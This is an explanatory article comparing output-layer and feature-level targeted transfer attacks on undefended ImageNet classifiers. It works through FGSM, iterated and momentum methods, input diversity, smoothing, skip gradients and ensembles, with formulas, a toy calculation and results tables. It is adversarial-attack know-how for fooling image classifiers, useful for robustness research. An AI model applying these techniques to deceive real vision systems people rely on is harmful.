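# Targeted transfer attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers: output-layer attacks and feature attacks compared

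## What does it take to force a chosen label on a classifier whose internals are hidden?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and very small changes to the photograph can fool them. For example, a classifier might label a picture of a goose "fire truck" after changes that a viewer barely notices. Such an altered picture is called an adversarial example. An attacker with a copy of the network can make one fairly easily. The task is much harder for an attacker who cannot look inside the network, does not test pictures on it beforehand, and wants it to return one particular wrong label. The usual approach, called a targeted transfer attack, is to compute the changes on another network that the attacker does have, then submit the altered picture to the target classifier in the hope that it produces the same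 label.

### One photograph's way through a network

Most experiments on these attacks use ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled photographs originally built for a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was made. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each carries one of 1,000 labels. Since 2012 there have been 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. A hand check of 1,500 test photographs found only five labelling mistakes. No category contains another, so "dog" does not appear beside "whippet", but 120 of the categories are dog breeds. Some labels are therefore closely related and others unrelated, which matters a good deal when an attacker tries to force errors.

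ResNet-50, for example, is a classifier that attack experiments often use, sometimes as the attacker's own network and sometimes as the one under attack. It belongs to the family of residual networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results. This gives each filter its own new grid, called a feature map, with high numbers wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. The filters move two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height, so the first layer yields 64 maps of 112 by 112.

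Later layers process the previous layer's maps in much the same way, and the maps become smaller and more numerous. The last convolutional stage produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7, according to the layer sizes in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the same network. The network averages each map to a single number, and a final layer turns these 2,048 averages into 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. Every layer between the picture and the logits is an intermediate layer.

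One more operation, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. If z_j is the logit of class j, the probability of class t is

p_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and under 1%. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is also the one with the largest logit.

An attacker also needs the gradient. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The same method can keep the weights fixed and calculate the effect of changing each pixel value in the picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient of a class score with respect to the image to visualise what the score depends on. This gradient consists of 150,528 numbers, one per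 pixel value, and the sign of each shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the score for "fire truck". The attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that increases the score, computes the gradient again at the new picture, and repeats.

Calculating the gradient involves every layer of the network and requires all its weights, so an attacker without the weights cannot calculate it.

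### Surrogate and victim

So the attacker computes the gradient on a *surrogate*, a network that the attacker owns and can inspect, and sends the finished image to the *victim*, the hidden network. Papers also call the surrogate the source, substitute or whitebox model, and the victim the target or blackbox model. Calling the victim the target can be confusing, because *target class* means the wrong label that the attacker wants the victim to output.

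An attacker who cannot see inside a network may still be able to query it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, distinguish black-box attacks with probing from those without. An attacker who can probe submits trial images and adjusts them based on the network's answers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides these query attacks into those that use the scores the victim returns and those that use only the label. A transfer attack uses neither the victim's scores nor its labels. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives the strictest version of this rule, allowing no queries to the victim while the attacker computes the image.

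In the standard "blackbox" test, the attacker knows quite a lot about the victim. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses the word to mean that the attacker has no access to the victim's gradients and assumes nothing about its architecture. The attacker does have a surrogate that performs the same task, and also has the ImageNet-1k training set, from which the victim learned. Both networks therefore choose from the same 1,000 labels. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar setup, in which the attacker knows the victim's training data and nothing else, not even how the victim resizes and crops incoming pictures. Many earlier tests had skipped the cropping. When Li and colleagues put it back, the victims' average accuracy under a basic attack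 rose slightly, from 86.16% to 87.79%.

Under these assumptions, a surrogate is easy to get. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) counts 56 classifiers trained on ImageNet in Torchvision, a free software library. An attacker has a harder task against a company's private classifier, trained on the company's own photographs and labels. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) treat that as a separate and stricter problem.

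The victims in the standard test are also *undefended*, meaning that they were trained on ordinary photographs with no precautions against attack. A defender could mix adversarial examples into the training data (adversarial training), clean each picture before it reaches the network, or add a detector that rejects suspicious input. In the contest that Kurakin and colleagues ran in 2017, the best defences classified more than 90% of the attack pictures correctly on average, although the winner classified only about 12% correctly under the attack that worked best against it. A success rate against an undefended network is therefore a poor guide to how well the same pictures would work against a defended one.

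### One label out of a thousand

On ImageNet, an *untargeted* attack succeeds if the victim gives any of the 999 wrong labels, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the victim gives the one label the attacker chose.

An attack that ignores the target class will rarely hit it by chance. If the attacker picks the target at random from the 999 wrong labels, only about 0.1% of the errors that such an attack causes will match it. Some targets are also harder to reach than others. Changing a husky's label to a similar breed takes a much smaller perturbation than changing it to "fire truck". *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that an attack that only pushes an image away from its true label can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. To get more interesting errors, Kurakin and colleagues aimed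 each image at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared untargeted and targeted attacks on 100 photographs and five networks. They computed alterations on one network at a time and tested the altered pictures on the other four. After an untargeted attack, the other networks still labeled between 5% and 39% of the pictures correctly, depending on the pair of networks, so most of the attacks succeeded. Targeted attacks produced the target label for every picture on the network used to compute them, but for only 0% to 4% of the pictures on the other networks. The typical change was about 23 levels on a scale of 255, which is more than most later tests allow.

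Part of the reason may be that few labels lie within easy reach. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and varied it in two directions, along one network's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. They recorded the label at every point of the resulting plane and found between 9 and 21 different labels, depending on the network. Moving through that plane soon changes the label from "anemone fish", but some 980 of the 1,000 labels don't appear in it at all. The count comes from one photograph and one plane, so it should not carry much weight, but it does show how an attack can easily find *an* error and have no route to a given one.

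Other evidence also suggests that forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error. In the 2017 contest, the best untargeted entry fooled the submitted defences about 78% of the time and the best targeted entry about 40%, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* puts its untargeted results in a supplement because all the methods it compares, which query the victim, succeeded almost every time. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues adjust the pixels 10 times for an untargeted attack and 300 times for a targeted one.

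### What the attacker may change, and what counts as success

The attacker's changes to a picture are called the perturbation, and the *perturbation budget* is the most that any single pixel value may move. Without this limit, the attacker could simply send a photograph of the target, such as a fire truck. Targeted tests usually set the budget at 16/255. Computers store each red, green or blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers then rescale to run from 0 to 1. So 16/255 is 16 levels on the original scale, or about 6.3% of the full range. A green value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. A value of 250 may drop to 234 but can only rise to 255, the top of the scale.

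The limit applies to each value separately, so it bounds the perturbation's L∞ norm, the size of its largest entry. The attacker can change all 150,528 values by the full 16 levels at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio stopped at 16 because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all. Results under different limits are not comparable, and untargeted tests often use stricter ones. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich and colleagues use 4/255 and 8/255 for untargeted attacks, which they consider simpler, and 16/255 for targeted ones.

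The whole problem now fits into a few symbols. Let x be the photograph, with values between 0 and 1, let t be the target class, and let v(x) be the label that the victim gives to x. The attacker wants a perturbation δ such that

v(x + δ) = t, with |δ_i| ≤ 16/255 and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

The attacker cannot compute v, so they choose a loss L that falls as the image becomes more like class t, as measured by the surrogate. They then search for the δ, within the same limits, that minimizes L(x + δ, t), using success on the surrogate as a proxy for success on the victim. Output-layer attacks calculate L from the surrogate's logits or probabilities, while feature attacks calculate it from the feature maps of intermediate layers. Both types of attack add the perturbation to the image.

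The *error rate* is the share of finished pictures that the victim misclassifies in any way, and the *targeted success rate* is the share that it assigns to the target class. If the target is "fire truck", a picture of a goose classified as "fire truck" counts towards both rates, while one classified as "black swan" counts only towards the error rate. The term "success rate" on its own can mean either one. Wang and colleagues, for instance, define attack success as any misclassification.

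Most researchers discard some photographs before measuring an attack's success. If the victim already labels the untouched goose a swan, the attack deserves no credit for the error. The surrogate must also be right, or the attack would start from a label other than the true one. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore score only photographs that both networks classify correctly. Liu and colleagues required all five of their networks to be right, and Li and colleagues drew 5,000 photographs that every victim in their benchmark classified correctly. With this filter, the error rate would be zero without the attack. But the filter presumably favours clear, easy photographs, and more so as the number of networks grows.

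With such a filter in place, every targeted success is also an error, so dividing the targeted success rate by the error rate gives the share of the victim's errors that land on the chosen label. This ratio is a simple measure of how well an attack is aimed. Inkawhich and colleagues ran one test with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the victim and a random target for each photograph. An output-layer attack that had won the 2017 contest caused errors on 45.5% of the pictures and reached the target on 2.2%, a ratio of just under 0.05. The best of their feature attacks caused errors on 81.7% and reached the target on 30.9%, a ratio of 0.38. An attack that ignored the target would have a ratio of about 0.001. The output-layer attack's ratio was nearly fifty times that, so it did carry some information about the target across to the victim, despite its low success rate.

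However, a higher ratio of targeted successes to errors does not always mean a better targeted attack. The simplest feature attack in the same test had an error rate of 64.3% and a targeted success rate of 18.1%, a ratio of 0.28. When Inkawhich and colleagues changed it to also push each picture away from its original class, the error rate rose to 91.9% and the targeted success rate to 23.4%. The ratio fell to 0.25, even though the second version produced the target label more often.

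## How do attacks on the output layer work, and why did they become the default?

Output-layer attacks usually use the cross-entropy loss,

L(x, t) = −ln p_t(x),

where p_t(x) is the surrogate's probability for the target class. At a probability of 2% the loss is about 3.9, and at 90% it is about 0.1. Training lowers the same loss for the correct labels, while the attacker changes the picture to lower it for a wrong one. Between 2014 and 2020 researchers worked out a series of rules for doing this, most of them small changes to an earlier one.

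### One step

The first of these rules, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the whole budget ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here y is the true label, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the picture, and sign replaces each entry with +1 or −1. This version is untargeted, since it raises the loss for the true label and leaves open which wrong label will replace it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the targeted version, which lowers the loss for the target class:

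x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)).

The method uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the picture, the largest increase would come from changing every value by the full budget, however small its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this to work. With a budget of ε per value, a weighted sum of n values whose weights have average size m can shift by εmn. For 150,528 values, a budget of 16/255 and an average weight of only 0.001, the shift is about 9.4, which is more than enough to overturn a lead of two or three between logits. On a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although with a much larger budget of a quarter of the full range.

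ImageNet networks are harder to fool. Kurakin and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 network, aiming for the least likely class with a budget of 16 levels. The network still labelled 29.5% of the pictures correctly after one step, but only 0.7% after many small steps.

### Many steps, worked by hand

The iterated method, which papers call I-FGSM or the basic iterative method (BIM), starts at x_0 = x and repeats a smaller step of size α:

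x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n − α · sign(∇L(x_n, t))).

Clip moves each value to the nearest one that the budget and the 0 to 255 scale allow. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the method in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They moved each value by one level per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16.

A toy classifier shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a picture has only four values, a = 100, b = 180, c = 250 and d = 60, and that the classifier computes three logits:

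z_goose = −1 − 0.1a + 0.1b − 0.05d

z_swan = −7 + 0.15d

z_truck = −17 + 0.1a − 0.1b + 0.1c

The logits for this picture are 4, 2 and 0, so the classifier predicts "goose" with a probability of 86.7%. The attacker wants it to predict "fire truck", has a budget of 16 levels, and takes steps of 10.

In a linear classifier, the loss gradient for a pixel value is its average weight across the three logits, weighted by class probability, minus its weight in the target's logit. For pixel value a, this gives 0.867 × (−0.1) + 0.117 × 0 + 0.016 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.185. The gradient is negative, so increasing a lowers the loss, and the attack adds 10 to a. The attack calculates the changes to the other pixel values the same way.

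| Value | Start | Gradient | After step 1 | Gradient | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | −0.185 | 110 | −0.085 | 116 (clipped from 120) |
| b | 180 | +0.185 | 170 | +0.085 | 164 (clipped from 160) |
| c | 250 | −0.098 | 255 (clipped from 260) | −0.076 | 255 (clipped from 265) |
| d | 60 | −0.026 | 70 | +0.095 | 60 |

The budget stops a and b in the second step. The top of the scale stops c in both.

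| Class | Start: logit, probability | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 4.0, 86.7% | 1.5, 9.0% | 0.8, 4.4% |
| Black swan | 2.0, 11.7% | 3.5, 66.5% | 2.0, 14.8% |
| Fire truck | 0.0, 1.6% | 2.5, 24.5% | 3.7, 80.8% |

After the first step the classifier outputs "black swan", which is wrong but is not the target class. This happens because raising d lowers the score for the goose, the main obstacle at the start, but greatly raises the score for the swan. Once the swan leads, the gradient for d changes sign and the second step undoes the change. A single FGSM step of 16 levels can't make this correction. It leaves d at 76, and the classifier outputs "black swan" with 66%, against 33% for "fire truck". Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM finds the exact optimum for a linear model with two classes. This is no longer guaranteed with three classes, or with the thousand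 in ImageNet.

### Random starts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point to the iterated method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, draw the start uniformly from all the pictures within the budget:

x_0 = x + u, with each u_i drawn at random between −ε and ε.

The targeted update is then the same as before, including the minus sign. "Projection" here means clipping, and Kurakin and colleagues, in their report on the 2017 contest, complain that the name is confusing because the iterated method without a random start projects in the same way. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that N steps of size ε/N from the original photograph can never leave the budget. The same steps from a random point can, so the random start makes clipping necessary.

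Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on small images (handwritten digits and 32-by-32 photographs), using 100,000 random starting points per image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget. They took the equal losses as a sign that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. The distances may matter more for a transfer attack, because if a surrogate has many different solutions with almost the same loss, the loss is little help in choosing one that also works on the victim.

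### Momentum and the 2017 competition

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step examples transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones, and they recommended single steps for attacking hidden networks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found the same drop in transfer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16. Untargeted FGSM fooled the surrogate, Inception v3, 72.3% of the time and a second network, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the surrogate every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time.

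Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of gradients and moves along its sign. In targeted form, starting from g_0 = 0:

g_(n+1) = μ · g_n + ∇L(x_n, t) / ‖∇L(x_n, t)‖₁

x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n − α · sign(g_(n+1))).

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Dividing by it gives every step's gradient the same total size, so one very steep step cannot outweigh the rest. The decay factor μ sets how much older gradients count. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1, which worked best in Dong and colleagues' tests, all past gradients count equally. In the toy example, the scaled gradients for d are −0.05 and then +0.28. Their sum is positive, so momentum leaves the second step unchanged. If the first gradient had been larger in magnitude than the second, d would have kept rising for another step.

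Momentum raised the error rate on Inception v4 to 48.8% and still fooled the surrogate every time. Dong and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. They suggest that a plain iterated attack follows small irregularities in the surrogate's loss into small regions that other networks do not share, while a running sum smooths the path. They did find that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum. But they also offer a simpler explanation, that pixel values moving steadily in one direction end up further from where they started. Both attacks obey the same 16-level limit, but the one with momentum may use more of it, and the larger perturbation alone could explain the better transfer.

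The method became famous through the 2017 contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Teams submitted programs that attacked or defended ImageNet classifiers, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret pictures. Dong and colleagues won both the targeted and untargeted attack tracks.

Their targeted entry involved more than the momentum formula. For budgets of 8 levels or more it attacked five networks at once, four of them adversarially trained, by computing the loss from a weighted average of their logits:

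z(x) = Σ_k w_k · z_k(x), with weights w_k that add up to 1.

The winning attack took 20 steps at these budgets, and 40 steps on two networks at smaller ones. The competition showed that momentum combined with a well-chosen group of surrogates could beat the other entries against defended classifiers. Many later papers use "the winner of the 2017 competition" as a baseline with one ordinary surrogate and one ordinary victim, a setting the competition did not test.

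### Three add-ons

Later work kept the cross-entropy loss and changed the gradient that goes into the update. Three of these changes recur throughout the literature.

*Diverse inputs* (DI) come from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, with probability p, the attacker resizes and pads the picture at random before giving it to the surrogate:

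x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n − α · sign(∇L(T(x_n), t))).

T applies the random transformation with probability p and otherwise leaves the picture unchanged. Xie and colleagues set p to 0.5, enlarged a picture 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 329, and placed it at a random position in a frame of zeros 330 pixels wide. Resizing and padding are differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient back to the original pixels. The idea comes from network training, where varied copies of each photograph keep a network from memorising details. Here the variation should keep the perturbation from depending on exactly how the pixels line up with the surrogate's filters. In Xie and colleagues' untargeted tests, the transformation raised the error rate that I-FGSM caused from 14.8% to 35.5% between the same two Inception networks.

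*Translation-invariant smoothing* (TI) begins with a similar idea. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a perturbation that would work on many slightly shifted copies of a picture. For shifts of up to k pixels in each direction there are (2k + 1)² copies, or 441 when k is 10, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. They assumed that shifting the picture by a few pixels leaves the surrogate's gradient almost unchanged. The attacker can then compute a single gradient, shift it back by each of the 441 offsets and average the results, which amounts to blurring it:

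x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n − α · sign(W * ∇L(x_n, t))).

W is a grid of weights, such as a bell-shaped one that gives small shifts more weight, and * is the sliding weighted sum used in a convolutional layer. TI was designed to attack defended classifiers. Dong and colleagues had noticed that undefended networks rely on similar regions of a picture while defended ones rely on others, and they hoped that blurring would tie the perturbation less closely to the surrogate's regions. By that argument, there is less reason to expect TI to improve transfer between two undefended networks.

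The *skip gradient method* (SGM) depends on the surrogate's architecture. A residual network such as ResNet-50 consists of blocks. Each block computes some function f of its input z and then adds the input back, so its output is z + f(z). The direct route for z is a skip connection. When the attacker computes the gradient backwards through the network, each block contributes a factor of 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and f′ from the block's own layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, shrink the second part:

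(1 + γf′₁)(1 + γf′₂)(1 + γf′₃) …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Multiplying out the gradient through three blocks gives eight terms, one for each route the gradient can take. Wu and colleagues use γ = 0.2 for multi-step attacks on ResNets. At that value, the route that skips all three blocks keeps its full weight, while the weight of the route through the layers of all three falls to 0.008. This changes only the gradient, not the picture's logits or loss. The idea came from a small experiment with untargeted attacks from ResNet-18 on VGG19, an older network without skip connections. Leaving out the layers of the last two blocks when computing the gradient raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%.

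All three are output-layer attacks, because their loss comes from the logits. SGM is the most similar to a feature attack, since it changes the gradient inside the network, but it never compares intermediate features with anything. An attacker can also combine the add-ons with each other and with momentum. This complicates any comparison with feature attacks, because an output-layer attack's results depend heavily on which of these parts it includes.

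### Why the output layer?

None of these papers defends the choice of the output layer at length, and there was little reason to question it, because the loss measures what the attacker wants. Once L(x, t) falls below ln 2 (about 0.69), the target class has more than half of the probability, so the surrogate must output it. A loss on intermediate features has no such threshold, because an image can resemble the target class in a middle layer and still receive another label.

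Output-layer attacks also became the default because they were convenient. Every pretrained classifier produces logits, and the software that trained it already computes the cross-entropy loss and its gradient. The attacker needs one photograph, one network and a few dozen gradient computations at most. Some alternatives required training first. Kurakin and colleagues describe one, the adversarial transformation network, a second network that learns to turn clean pictures into adversarial ones and, once trained, produces each picture quickly.

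The attacks also looked nearly perfect on the surrogate. In Dong and colleagues' untargeted tests, MI-FGSM fooled each of the four ordinary networks at least 98.5% of the time when it could use their gradients. Targeted versions succeeded more than 99% of the time on groups of six surrogates. Because the optimisation seemed solved, it was natural to attribute the remaining failures to overfitting and to look for better steps, more varied inputs or more surrogates.

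Output-layer attacks became the default largely because they did well on untargeted transfer, the easier task. When Dong and colleagues computed untargeted examples on three ordinary networks together, the examples fooled a fourth, Inception v3, 87.9% of the time. The field judged progress by results like this, and the papers on momentum, diverse inputs, smoothing and skip gradients all relied mainly on untargeted tests. Dong and colleagues wrote that their findings held across attack settings and put the targeted results in an appendix. There, even with six surrogates and the budget tripled to 48 levels, their attacks reached the target on fewer than 18% of pictures for every victim.

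### Similar boundaries

Researchers also had a theory of why such attacks should transfer. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its label changes. If separately trained networks have nearly the same decision boundaries, an image pushed well across one network's boundary will probably cross another's too.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close different models' decision boundaries are. They trained neural networks and simpler models on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and detecting malicious Android apps. From each test input, they moved in a straight line until a model's label changed, and recorded the distance. They did this in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest input of another class, and towards a random input with a different label. For most pairs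 of models, in all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the input.

For two neural networks classifying the digits, the first network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. These are straight-line distances with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 2 would typically cross both boundaries, and the attack used one of length 5. Adversarially training the second network widened the gap between the boundaries only to 0.63.

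The same paper contains reasons for caution. The boundaries matched much less closely when the attacker's model was a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 mutually perpendicular directions that led to an error on a small fully connected network, of which 25 also fooled a second one. For convolutional networks, which are closer to ImageNet classifiers, the figures were about 15 and 2. They also constructed a case in which transfer fails completely. They altered pictures of 3s and 7s so that the signs of two central pixels revealed the digit, but only to a model that could multiply the two values. A model that used this clue and one that could not were both accurate and easy to attack, but neither one's adversarial examples fooled the other.

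A more basic limit is that Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance to the first change of label, whatever the new label was. That suits an untargeted attack. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) states that an adversarial example transfers exactly when it lies across any of the victim's own boundaries from the original. A targeted attack also needs the victim to have the target class on the far side, and two networks could have nearly the same boundary around "goose" but different classes beyond it. Liu and colleagues had drawn their networks' boundaries on a single plane and found them well aligned, and they offered this alignment as a partial explanation of untargeted transfer.

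## Why did early output-layer attacks fail to carry a target label to another network?

Despite these similar boundaries, a second network hardly ever returned the target label in the early tests.

### The early results

In the five-network test above, targeted examples computed on one network reached the target on at most 4% of pictures on another. Liu and colleagues took 100 steps with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the size of recent gradients, and the loss had levelled off by the end, so the failure was not due to a weak attack. Increasing the perturbation from 23 levels to about 31 didn't help either, as transfer was still between 0% and 5%. However, Liu and colleagues chose targets by hand that were far in meaning from the true labels, which probably made the task harder than it would have been with random targets.

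Their remedy was to attack several networks at once, a group that papers call an ensemble. If p_t^(k) is the target's probability on network k, the loss is

L(x, t) = −ln Σ_k w_k · p_t^(k)(x), with weights w_k that add up to 1.

Attacking several networks at once should help, because a picture that they all assign to the target is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five networks together, with equal weights, and tested the pictures on the fifth. The target label carried over to ResNet-50 on 46% of pictures, to ResNet-101 on 43%, to ResNet-152 on 38%, to VGG-16 on 24% and to GoogLeNet on 11%. The attack changed the pictures by about 30 levels, but single-network attacks of that size had failed, so the gain came from combining networks. Similar architectures probably helped too, because the four networks attacked included two other ResNets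 when the fifth was a ResNet, but no close relative of VGG-16 or GoogLeNet when the fifth was one of those.

This loss can be low even when the attack fails on one member of the ensemble. If three networks give the target a probability of almost 100% and the fourth gives it almost none, the average is about 75% and the loss is only about 0.29. In one ensemble that included GoogLeNet, GoogLeNet classified only 63% of the finished images as the target.

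Targeted success rates with a single surrogate had barely improved by 2020. In the test by Inkawhich and colleagues from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, described earlier, about one in twenty of the momentum attack's errors hit the target. Random-start PGD did worse in the same test, with 21.4% errors and 0.6% targeted successes. Their second paper that year, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, reports baselines for eight pairs of networks. Each figure covers 75,000 attacks (15,000 photographs with five random targets each), at 10 steps and a budget of 16/255.

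| Surrogate | Victim | Momentum: errors | Momentum: target reached | With skip gradient: errors | With skip gradient: target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 44.7% | 3.0% | 47.4% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 48.7% | 1.5% | 51.9% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 41.4% | 3.2% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 54.9% | 0.1% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 46.2% | 2.3% | 54.8% | 4.7% |
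| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 49.6% | 1.3% | 53.8% | 2.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | 44.6% | 5.5% | 51.4% | 10.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 | 58.5% | 1.0% | 66.1% | 3.2% |

Targeted transfer worked best between two DenseNets, where about one error in eight was the target label. MobileNetV2 made the most errors, but few of them were the target label, so a network that is easy to fool will not necessarily predict the label the attacker chose.

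### Two maps that disagree

One explanation is geometric and can be shown on a flat map, with the goose photograph at the origin and the surrogate's route to "fire truck" running due east. On the surrogate's map, "goose" fills a circle of radius 4 centred on the origin, and "fire truck" fills a circle of radius 3 centred 10 units to the east. On the victim's slightly different map, the goose circle has a radius of 5, the fire truck circle is 4 units further north, and "black swan" covers the ground in between.

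An attack on the surrogate moves the image 10 units east, to the centre of the surrogate's fire truck circle. On the victim's map, that point is 4 units from the centre of the fire truck circle, which has a radius of 3, so the victim returns "black swan". An untargeted attack is much less sensitive to the difference between the maps, because moving more than 5 units in any direction takes the image out of the "goose" region on both. An attacker who has both maps can stop 2 units north of the first endpoint, inside both fire truck circles. An ensemble attack tries to find such a point.

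Liu and colleagues drew a real map of this kind for their anemone fish image. One axis ran towards a targeted example computed on four surrogate networks, with ResNet-101 held out. The surrogates' target regions lined up well. ResNet-101's target region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller, so on this map it was in the right place but harder to hit. This case favours transfer, though, because the axis came from an ensemble and already pointed towards a region that all four surrogates shared.

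Their other measurements also suggest partial overlap. The cosine between two networks' gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.01 to 0.04. Two random directions among 150,528 pixel values would typically give about 0.003, so the gradients align only slightly more than chance would predict. When untargeted examples from VGG-16 fooled two networks at once, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. Some of that agreement comes from labels that networks often give to altered pictures, such as "jigsaw puzzle", but unrelated regions would be unlikely to produce this much.

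The distance to the target also matters. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ranked the wrong classes by their scores on each original image. A cross-entropy attack with 300 steps, momentum, diverse inputs and smoothing transferred the target 89.9% of the time when it was the highest-ranked wrong class. The rate fell to 49.7% for the class ranked 200th and 25.1% for the lowest-ranked class. This fits the maps, which can differ more over a longer distance. But the geometry mostly describes the failure and doesn't explain why the attack ends at a point outside the victim's target region.

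### Overfitting to the surrogate

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that early layers build features any network needs for the task, while later layers process them in ways specific to one network. A gradient that starts at the output passes back through all the later layers, so the perturbation may depend on how that particular network processes features.

The gains from ensembles and the skip gradient method fit this account, but they are not evidence for the last layers in particular. An ensemble reduces the effect of a single network's peculiarities at every depth, and the skip gradient method weakens blocks throughout the network.

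Some of the overfitting may come more from the input image than from the depth of the network. Zhao and colleagues found that diverse inputs alone raised targeted transfer substantially, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. They think varied inputs reduce overfitting, while momentum steadies the steps without aiming them more accurately at the target class. Testing whether the last layers are the main problem requires comparing attacks from different depths, as Inkawhich and colleagues later did.

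### The vanishing gradient

The most common explanation is that the cross-entropy loss stops providing a useful gradient once the attack begins to succeed on the surrogate. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) argued this in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, and *S⁴ST* (2024) and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still give it as a reason why targeted attacks are hard.

The argument starts from the loss written in logits:

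L = −ln p_t = −z_t + ln Σ_j e^(z_j).

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1, and ∂L/∂z_i = p_i for every other class i.

So the attack raises the target's logit with strength 1 − p_t and lowers each rival's with strength p_i. The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_t, so this factor can come out in front. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the picture is

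∇L = −(1 − p_t) · [∇z_t − Σ_(i≠t) q_i · ∇z_i], where q_i = p_i / (1 − p_t).

Because the weights q_i add up to 1, the bracket is the gradient of the target's logit minus a weighted mean of the gradients of its rivals' logits. The factor 1 − p_t sets the overall scale. As p_t rises from 0.9 to 0.9999, that factor shrinks from 0.1 to 0.0001, while the target's lead in logits, with only one rival, grows only from 2.2 to 9.2. The gradient is then a thousandth of what it was at 0.9, yet a lead of 9 on the surrogate may not be enough for a victim with different boundaries.

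Li and colleagues measured how much the gradients shrank over 20 steps on ten images. They also found that successive perturbations became more and more alike, which they call "noise curing". In their account, the large early gradients dominate the momentum sum, and the late ones are too small to change its direction.

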